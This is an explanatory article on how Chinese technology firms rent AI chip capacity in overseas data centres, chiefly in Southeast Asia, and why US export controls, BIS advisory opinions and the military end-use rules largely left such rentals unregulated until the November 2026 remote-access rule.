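# Chinese Firms in Overseas Data Centres: The Limits of US Export Controls and of Secondary Sanctions

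## How do Chinese firms use data centres outside China, and how much do they rent?

Chinese technology companies rent computing power in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and other third countries. They do so largely because American companies design the best AI chips and the United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. Until November 2026, US law did not clearly forbid a Chinese company from using such a chip over a network if the chip stayed outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required overseas data centres to obtain a US licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain one, according to *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The rule's effect will depend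 partly on how much computing power Chinese firms were renting, from whom and on what terms.

### What a data centre rents out

An AI data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them. The chips inside are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs. Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the H200 has more memory. Its B200 belongs to the newer, faster Blackwell generation.

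Chip models differ so much in speed that analysts convert them all into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses this unit with the caveat that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect a chip's performance in practice.

Customers want the chips to train AI models and to run them. In training, a program feeds a model vast quantities of text or other data and adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. The chips must exchange partial results constantly, so a large training run needs thousands of them in one place, joined by very fast connections, for weeks or months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and the Washington think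 tank cites experts who expect the number to reach the millions by 2030. Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding. Each user request is a separate small job, and an operator can spread the jobs over many groups of chips, including older or weaker ones.

Customers can do both through cloud computing, in which they rent the power of semiconductors over the internet and never need physical access to them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The customer sends data and a program to the servers, which run the program and send back the result. For a training run, the result is a file of weights. Remote access means using a chip's computing power over a network without ever receiving the chip.

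Rental contracts range from an hour on a few chips to several years on an entire cluster, and operators have a financial reason to prefer longer ones. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports a cost model, cited by the investment firm Natixis, in which a cluster of B200 chips bought mostly with borrowed money must be rented out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. A large Chinese tenant willing to sign for years solves the operator's main financial problem, which is keeping the cluster rented.

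### Licences, and why US law still applies abroad

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go abroad or pass to someone else. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A licence permits a particular transaction or set of transactions. The supplier applies to BIS, stating what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and BIS may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Below, "advanced AI chips" means the processors, and the servers that contain them, listed in EAR entries 3A090 and 4A090.

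The EAR still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end use or end user within a single foreign country. They also cover many chips that were never in the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors with American technology, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes the controls in place since 2022 as covering chips produced with US inputs and technology. A Malaysian company therefore needs a US licence to resell an Nvidia server to a buyer in Shanghai, even if neither company has an American owner, employee or office.

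Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the destination or on who owns the buyer. China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates (the 2023 headquarters rule). The rule therefore covers a subsidiary registered in Singapore if its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in Beijing.

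Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state threatens to impose on foreigners for dealing with its target, even when those dealings have no link to the state making the threat.

### Owning, leasing, renting by the hour, and smuggling

A Chinese group can use chips abroad most directly by owning them through an overseas subsidiary, but the 2023 headquarters rule requires a licence for this. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which draws on a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026. Approval would have added about as much computing power as all Chinese firms were then renting abroad. The applications are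 good evidence of how much more computing power these two companies wanted.

Leasing a whole cluster from a non-Chinese operator avoided the ownership problem and became the usual arrangement. Natixis calculates that 84 per cent of data centres in Southeast Asia use co-location, in which one company owns the building and rents space to others who install their own servers. A property company may therefore own the site and a cloud company the servers, with banks lending to both, while the Chinese customer has only a contract for computing time and has bought nothing on the EAR's control list. Below, "data centre operator" means the company that runs the servers and rents out their computing power.

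American companies have also been suppliers. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese firms also use data centres outside Asia. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a piece by the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

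A smaller customer can open an account with a cloud company and pay by the hour for anything from a few chips to a few hundred. This suits experiments, adjusting an existing model, and inference. There is very little evidence on how much computing power Chinese firms rent this way. ChinaTalk's projections of frontier computing power, for instance, exclude most hourly rentals because they count only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, on the reasoning that frontier training needs large clusters.

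Chinese firms can also rent computing power inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is probably happening but notes that information is much more limited. It reasonably infers that Chinese companies would prefer third countries because Washington has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within US borders. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60 per cent. Her figure is an estimate of what the law allowed, and nobody has published a measurement of actual use. The November 2026 rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States.

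Smuggling differs from renting in that the smuggler delivers the chip itself to a buyer without the required licence. The offence is moving the hardware, regardless of who computes with it. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. 80,000 Hours puts that network's actual and attempted shipments at $160 million or more. Kondi, writing for the research group C4ADS, traced other routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

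Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. A company can both rent out chips and smuggle them, because a cloud firm that lawfully imports servers is well placed to pass some of them on to China. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on suspicion of doing this. A count of rented chips should exclude smuggled ones, as the better estimates do.

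### Three reported cases

In the best-known early account, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and they planned to train a model there and fly home with it. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months, according to a retelling by 80,000 Hours. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the cluster would have had about 2,400, which is enough for serious work but far fewer than a leading model needs.

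The Wall Street Journal first reported the episode in June 2025, and according to Asia Times the newspaper said that the engineers did not appear to have violated any law. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had breached domestic rules. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to an AFP report in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry neither confirmed nor denied the episode. The evidence is one newspaper's unusually detailed account of how one customer operated, which cannot show how common the practice was.

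In November 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. They said offshore training had risen steadily since the Trump administration moved in April 2025 to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

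The article also described limits on the practice. Chinese firms were turning to Chinese-made chips for inference. They could not take private data out of China, so any model they customised with a local client's records had to stay there. DeepSeek was training its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export controls.

That report's weakness is that it relies on two unnamed sources, and Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper. Later evidence is consistent with it, however. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that after the November 2026 rule appeared, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be delayed. He would have little reason to tell investors this if Tencent could do without the chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted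 by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, thinks that Alibaba and Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, rely more on overseas centres than other developers do.

Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which Business Standard names as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States has never allowed Blackwell chips into China, so the laboratories must have rented them abroad or used smuggled ones. DePue's method does not show which. The finding on DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times account, because a stock of chips from before the controls would contain no Blackwells.

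The third case is a plan for a single large cluster. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of roughly 36,000 B200s. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles them around Nvidia's chips, and that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. A B200 performs somewhat more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so the planned cluster would be equivalent to around 80,000 H100s.

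TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) notes that Aolani had previously operated about $100 million of hardware. The plan was to make it about 25 times larger through one Chinese tenant. There is better evidence that this plan existed than there is for the other two cases, because Nvidia confirmed that it had no objection and called the arrangement consistent with the export controls of the time. It was still a plan, and bankers began to reassess the financing after the November rule came out.

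### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

The most widely quoted estimate was published in October 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute added up the chips that China makes, imports legally or obtains through smugglers, and the capacity that Chinese firms use through foreign cloud companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press summary, gives the total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which Chinese firms rent about 1 million, and 8.8 million in 2027, of which they would rent 2.8 million. Those figures put the rented share at 22 per cent in 2026 and 32 per cent in 2027, though Natixis quotes the institute at 23 and 32 per cent. Natixis adds that Southeast Asia hosts about two thirds of the rented capacity. On the institute's figures, smuggled chips supply a further fifth of China's total.

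The forecast for 2027 predates the new rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what Chinese firms would have rented without it.

In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that about a fifth of China's computing power was rented, compared with more than a third in its April article. Most of the change seems to come from a higher estimate of the total, not from a change in the rentals. The April article put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a third of that is a little under 1 million. The November model has about 1.2 million rented, which implies a total near 6 million. The published figures for rented capacity therefore cluster around 1 million or slightly more, while the figures for the rest of China's computing power are much less settled, in large part because of smuggling.

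A share of a fifth or a quarter understates how much the rented chips matter for training, because they are in much larger clusters than China's domestic chips, and frontier training runs need large clusters. When ChinaTalk counts only computing power that could train the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third.

All these numbers depend on identifying the tenants. Researchers can track the construction of a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, but they can rarely see the contract. By ChinaTalk's count, Epoch AI's data show sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and Batam, a nearby Indonesian island, adding about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for roughly 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. The link is often indirect. DayOne, which runs the two largest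 of the three, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, which seems the most likely candidate, but DayOne does not name the company.

Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant, counting only those it can identify. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. These are shares of all data centre capacity, not of AI chips alone, so they are not directly comparable with the estimates above. ChinaTalk said it was confident in its earlier total only to within an order of magnitude. The evidence supports a claim that Chinese firms rent on the order of a million H100-equivalents abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, but it is too imprecise to support an argument that depends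 on the difference between 20 and 25 per cent.

### Why Singapore stands out

Most of the rented chips are outside Singapore, although almost every account of this trade mentions it. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, but it is short of land and its government rations growth. The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN races to attract data-centre investment as spending nears US$30bn* reports that the latest round of applications, which closed in March 2026, offered only 200 megawatts. Johor has taken much of the demand that Singapore could not meet. Natixis links around 15 per cent of Singapore's capacity to China, compared with more than 45 per cent in both Malaysia and Thailand.

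Singapore supplies the company, the bank and the contract. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post, *Rewriting ASEAN’s AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026), calls Singapore an intermediary between capital, computing infrastructure and customers. Aolani, which is based in Singapore and plans a cluster in Malaysia, fits this description, as does Megaspeed, which built data centres across the region.

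Nvidia's accounts reflect the same division of labour. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that about 22 per cent of Nvidia's sales were booked in Singapore, but only about 1 per cent were physically delivered there. Multinational companies often centralise their purchasing in one office and have the goods delivered to another country, and Singapore is a popular place for such offices. Some commentators were therefore wrong to treat the gap as a measure of smuggling. Still, an American official can learn very little from a Singaporean billing address about where a chip will run, and even less about who will use it.

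In March 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases that the press linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to China. The government said that servers shipped from the United States to Singapore had gone on to Malaysia, and that it did not know where they ended up.

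## Why did renting a chip abroad not count as exporting it?

Before 19 November 2026, the EAR applied when someone shipped a controlled item, passed it to a new user in the same country, or sent controlled software or technical information across a border. A customer who rented computing power from a data centre received none of those things. BIS had told a cloud company in 2009 that selling computing power was a service outside its regulations, and lawyers widely cited that advice. Law firms differ on how clear the law was. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says simply that Chinese companies were able to rent, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the law on such rentals "less settled" than the law on sales.

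### One rental, step by step

Suppose in early 2024 a company owned and based in Singapore buys 500 servers with eight H100s each, or 4,000 chips in total, from an American manufacturer. The company installs them in Singapore and rents the whole cluster for a year to an AI company in Beijing, which trains a model on it and downloads the weights.

The purchase is an ordinary export. The servers leave the United States, and the manufacturer, as the exporter, has to work out whether it needs a licence. In 2024 it would need one if the servers were going to certain countries or to a company headquartered in China. Singapore was not one of those countries and the buyer is Singaporean, so it needs no licence.

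The answer would be the same if the servers were made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule brings such foreign-made goods under the EAR, but it covered advanced AI chips only if they were going to one of the same countries or if a company headquartered in China was a party to the deal.

Installing the servers does not move them across a border, and the operator is now their end user, which the EAR define as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. Signing the lease would be a transfer (in-country), and would need a licence, if it made the Beijing company the new end user. That company will use the chips but never receive them, so on the ordinary reading the end user has not changed, though this step was the weakest in the legal case for renting.

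The Beijing company then uploads its own training data and program from China to Singapore. While the program runs, the company sends instructions and receives progress reports, but the chips stay in their racks.

When training ends, the customer sends the model's weights from Singapore to Beijing. Because the customer starts that transfer and gains from it, on BIS's reasoning the customer, not the operator, is responsible for it. The customer would need a licence only if the EAR controlled the weights, and in 2024 the EAR had no entry for model weights. The Beijing company ends up with the same model it could have trained on smuggled chips at home, and nobody has needed a licence at any step.

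### BIS's advice to cloud companies

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing. Companies relied instead on advisory opinions, letters in which BIS applies its rules to facts a company has described. BIS (2009) sent the most important one on 13 January 2009 to a company that had asked about computing over a network.

The company's main question was whether providing computing power fell under the EAR if no controlled software or technology was transferred. BIS answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This reasoning depends entirely on what the customer receives, so it makes no difference how powerful the computer is or what the customer does with it.

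BIS also considered who exports the results of a computation. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to control the sending of an item out of the country, and that authority belongs to a party who gets the main benefit of the transaction. The customer gets that benefit when it downloads its results. A foreign customer cannot be the exporter because it is not in the United States, but BIS concluded that the provider would not be the exporter either unless it was acting as the customer's agent. BIS was writing about exports from the United States, but the same reasoning fits a Singaporean operator, which neither starts the download nor gains much from it.

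BIS added that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. DeButts (2014), a lawyer summarising the opinions, took the advice to mean that providers need not police what their users send. An operator in Singapore therefore had no general duty under the EAR to find out whether a tenant was Chinese.

The 2009 opinion had limits. A provider that sent controlled software, or technical instructions that were not public, to a customer would be exporting them. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist certain missile or weapons programmes. If a provider had received a computer under a licence or an exemption that barred some nationalities from using it, the bar still applied when the provider rented the computer out. BIS waived that last restriction only where users used a changing pool of machines and nobody could tell which one a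 given user was on.

BIS could restrict remote access when it had a licence to attach conditions to. It did so in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allowed case-by-case approval of H200-class chips for China. Under its conditions, the recipient in China must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A shipment to Singapore needed no licence, so it carried no such condition.

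Two later opinions extended the advice. BIS's archived list of *Advisory Opinions* includes a January 2011 letter on cloud computing and "deemed exports". The EAR treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as a deemed export to that person's country. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed whether a foreigner who runs a program on an American server, without downloading it, has received an export of software. BIS said no, because the user sends in data and gets processed data back while the program stays on the server. However, BIS warned that technology might be exported in the process.

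BIS's 2009 letter gave data centre operators in 2024 good protection, though less than a regulation would have. The company that wrote to BIS had described customers sharing a pool of scattered machines, on which the provider could not see what anyone was running. An operator that rents 4,000 chips to one tenant for a year knows who the tenant is and which machines it is using, and BIS had warned that any departure from the facts it was given might change the answer. But BIS's main conclusion depended on the provider shipping nothing, which was as true of a dedicated cluster as of a shared one.

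### Why Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence

The licence requirement of October 2022 covered only China and Macau. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to many more countries, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. The extension used three existing groups of countries: those that raise national security concerns (D:1), those that raise concerns about missile technology (D:4) and those under a US arms embargo (D:5). It exempted any that also appeared in either of two groups of more trusted countries.

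BIS drew up these groups to address concerns about weapons, before anyone was renting out AI clusters in Johor. They included much of the Middle East but neither Singapore nor Malaysia. BIS first required a licence for those two countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, in its November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

For three years, a supplier could send thousands of chips to an operator in Johor without applying to BIS for a licence, and nobody had to tell BIS who the tenants would be. A licence requirement would have given BIS an occasion to ask about tenants and set conditions, though it would not necessarily have stopped the trade. In the countries outside D:5 where exports did need a licence, BIS said it would presume approval for most buyers and denial for those with a parent company in China or another D:5 country.

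### Buying the same chips

If the Beijing company in the example instead registered a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary bought the 500 servers, the chips, building, staff and finished model could all be the same as before. But the 2023 headquarters rule required a licence for this sale if the seller knew about the Chinese parent. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller could not safely ignore obvious signs of who owned the buyer.

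BIS said it wanted the rule because it worried that Chinese companies would set up cloud or data servers in other countries and continue training AI models there. Its example of a target was a cloud provider headquartered in China and operating abroad. But the rule applied to the company that acquired the hardware, so a Chinese company that rented it from a Singaporean operator could do the training BIS feared and stay outside the rule as most people read it.

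BIS knew this. In the same document, it asked the public what further regulations might be needed for customers who develop large AI models through a cloud provider, and how a provider could identify them. BIS would have had little reason to ask if it thought its rules already covered those customers. Members of Congress understood the law the same way. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, told colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to such access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS first said in November 2026 that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company uses most of a data centre's computing power.

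BIS also asked for help defining where a company is "headquartered" and finding ways for sellers to check it. Ownership can be hard to trace through several holding companies. But under the ordinary reading of the rule, a seller had to investigate only the buyer, not the buyer's tenants.

### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed another approach to renting, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not treat renting as an export. It rested on emergency powers and two executive orders, one from January 2021 on cyber threats and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, rather than on the ECRA.

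BIS had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day in office. The proposal appears never to have taken effect. Even if it had, it would have done little about the Singaporean operator, because it covered American providers and foreign resellers of their services, not independent foreign companies renting out their own servers.

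### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. Exemptions depended on where the buyer was located and headquartered. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the eighteen close allies that received the best terms.

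The Singaporean operator's supplier would therefore have needed a licence for the 500 servers, unless an exemption applied. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million units a year of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 1,700 H100s, so an order of 4,000 would have been too large. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the operator could also have applied for approved status as a data centre, which came with conditions on security and on who could have access.

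BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also required buyers using the main exemption for allied countries to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not rent the chips to companies headquartered outside those countries for training the most advanced models. The certificate did not cover inference or smaller training runs.

The rule's most original provision created an entry in the control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes the entry as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The foreign direct product rule already covered goods made in foreign factories with controlled American equipment, and BIS extended it to these weights. BIS in effect treated a data centre full of American chips as such a factory, and a model trained there as its product. Weights trained in Singapore would have come under US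 law, and the Beijing company would have needed a licence to download them.

When cloud providers helped train such a model for a company headquartered outside the allied group, BIS also expected them to ask whether the customer intended to export it. BIS warned that if the customer then exported the model without a licence, the provider could be liable for aiding and abetting the violation.

The threshold would have left a good deal of training uncontrolled. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical in training, 4,000 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the Beijing company in the example would finish its one-year lease well short of the limit. The cluster of 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would pass the limit in about five weeks. Since the entry covered only closed-weight models, a company could also avoid the control by publishing its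 weights.

The rule took effect on publication, but BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Nvidia and its rival AMD had argued that the limits would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI, and the European Commission objected to second-tier status for some EU members (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

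Those complaints were about limits on friendly countries, and none defended renting chips to Chinese companies. But the restrictions on remote access and model weights were part of the same rule and went unenforced with the rest of it. BIS published guidance on training models for Chinese companies the same day, though it addressed military and weapons uses.

### A year of doubt about purchases

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also created uncertainty about the rules for purchases. The 2023 headquarters rule was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it left the part covering less powerful chips there but moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that requirement, which left room for argument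 about whether it would still enforce the part it had moved.

Read literally, the announcement meant that a supplier would need a licence to sell weaker AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but BIS would not enforce the requirement for the best ones. Some lawyers never read it that way. The analysis on Mondaq, written at the time, says that BIS had announced no change to the older controls, including those on companies anywhere in the world with a parent in China. But enough companies were unsure that BIS was still receiving questions a year later.

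BIS had announced the policy in a press release without repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. A shipment of H100s to a Singaporean company in early 2026 therefore still legally needed a licence, although BIS was not asking for one. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft rule to rescind and replace parts of the scheme, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

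On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the decision would have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but found that it added to the confusion.

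BIS settled the question about purchases on 31 May 2026, when it stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 headquarters rule still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS reasoned that the headquarters rule was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered the headquarters rule.

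This reading is more convincing, because the alternative would mean that BIS had accidentally dropped one of its main controls on China in an announcement about the rest of the world. But BIS could have prevented the doubt with one sentence in May 2025. Until further notice, the guidance also did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres already in operation to stop using or servicing their chips, if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. Rosenbaum and Levitt observe that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor said when further notice might come.

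The guidance concerned exports to Chinese-headquartered companies and did not mention remote access. A Singaporean operator renting chips to a customer in Beijing was in much the same position on 1 June 2026 as in early 2024.

The table lists the main changes between October 2022 and October 2026.

| Date | What changed | Effect on renting chips outside China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and Macau | None; renting becomes more attractive |
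| 17 November 2023 | BIS extends the requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate | Restricts Chinese-owned data centres abroad; on the usual reading, not rental from others |
| 29 January 2024 | BIS proposes that US cloud companies identify foreign customers | None; the proposal appears never to have taken effect |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with most compliance due from 15 May | Would have limited some rentals and controlled the most advanced closed models |
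| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Removes those limits in practice and raises doubt about the 2023 headquarters rule |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | None outside China; buyers in China must screen remote users |
| 12 May 2026 | The GAO decides that the non-enforcement policy is a rule that must go to Congress | None in practice |
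| 31 May 2026 | BIS states that the 2023 headquarters rule has applied throughout | Confirms the control on purchases and does not address rental |

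## Did it matter whether a firm had ties to the Chinese military?

The 2023 headquarters rule required a licence for any company headquartered in China to buy advanced AI chips, whether or not it had military ties. On the usual reading of the law before November 2026, almost every Chinese company could rent computing power, including one that BIS had listed for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Military ties made a legal difference to a rental only in narrow cases. The common account that US controls spared Chinese companies without close military ties is therefore wrong about chip purchases and misleading about rentals.

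### Selling to military customers

Section 744.21 of the EAR, the general rule on military customers, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that an item is intended for a "military end use" in China or for a Chinese "military end user". BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end use as building the item into military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, civilian intelligence agencies and anyone else whose activities are intended to support a military end use. A private software company that works on missile guidance would therefore qualify, but a company would not qualify just because its headquarters are in China.

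BIS publishes a Military End-User List, which is complete for firms outside China but not for those inside it, where suppliers must judge unlisted customers for themselves. An unlisted Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese arms maker is therefore not a military end user under this section, although a supplier would still need a licence if it knew the goods were for military use in China.

Section 744.21 covers every item subject to the EAR for Russia, but only certain items for China. The August 2026 version of the China list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, omits 3A090 and 4A090, the entries for advanced AI chips. The omission has limited effect because suppliers already needed a licence to send those chips to China or to a Chinese company abroad. The list does include entry 5A992, and BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated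 Circuits* (2025) classifies some AI servers under a subdivision of that entry, so the military rule appears to cover those servers.

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A Chinese defence contractor that rented the Singaporean cluster described earlier would not receive any item, so the rule would apply only if the lease counted as an in-country transfer, which was doubtful for any rental. BIS had a somewhat better argument here than with a civilian tenant, because an operator that lets its chips be used for weapons work has arguably changed their end use, and a change in end use also counts as a transfer.

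### Military intelligence and the work of Americans

Section 744.22 covers more goods but fewer customers. It requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary laptop, if the supplier knows the item is at least partly for Chinese military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the customers as the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed services, and names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Selling to such an organisation does not make a company one, but the company's own suppliers may still need a licence if they know their goods will help to build or run military equipment for the bureau. BIS presumes it will refuse applications under either section.

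Section 744.22 also depends on someone supplying an item, whereas section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" may do even if no item is supplied. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not support certain work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or support Chinese military intelligence. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work, and the examples include financing and servicing.

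This was the one military rule that clearly covered computing power sold as a service. An American cloud company could not knowingly rent chips to the Intelligence Bureau, even if the chips never left their racks. The rule would not bind a Singaporean operator, which is not a US person, but it would bind an American engineer on the operator's staff or an American bank that lent it money, if they knew what the tenant was doing.

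Section 744.6 does not cover ordinary military customers. An American cloud company that rented chips to a Chinese shipyard designing a frigate would not break this section, though US law on arms exports might still prevent the deal. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed wider limits on Americans' dealings with foreign militaries and a new category of customers that support them. BIS had not added those limits to section 744.6 by August 2026, although by then the section also restricted Americans' help with advanced chip manufacturing in China.

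### What an operator had to know

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how these rules could apply to AI training. BIS's policy statement describes three situations in which a company might need a licence:

- A supplier sends advanced AI chips to a data centre operator, knowing that the operator will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country.
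- Someone makes an in-country transfer of chips that an operator already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- A US person provides support or a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

Under the BIS guidance, a company needed a licence only if it also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. This condition is easy to miss because BIS states it once, above the list. Without it, the guidance would have restricted most of the training that Chinese companies did abroad, but an operator that knew only that its tenant was Chinese did not need a licence under the guidance.

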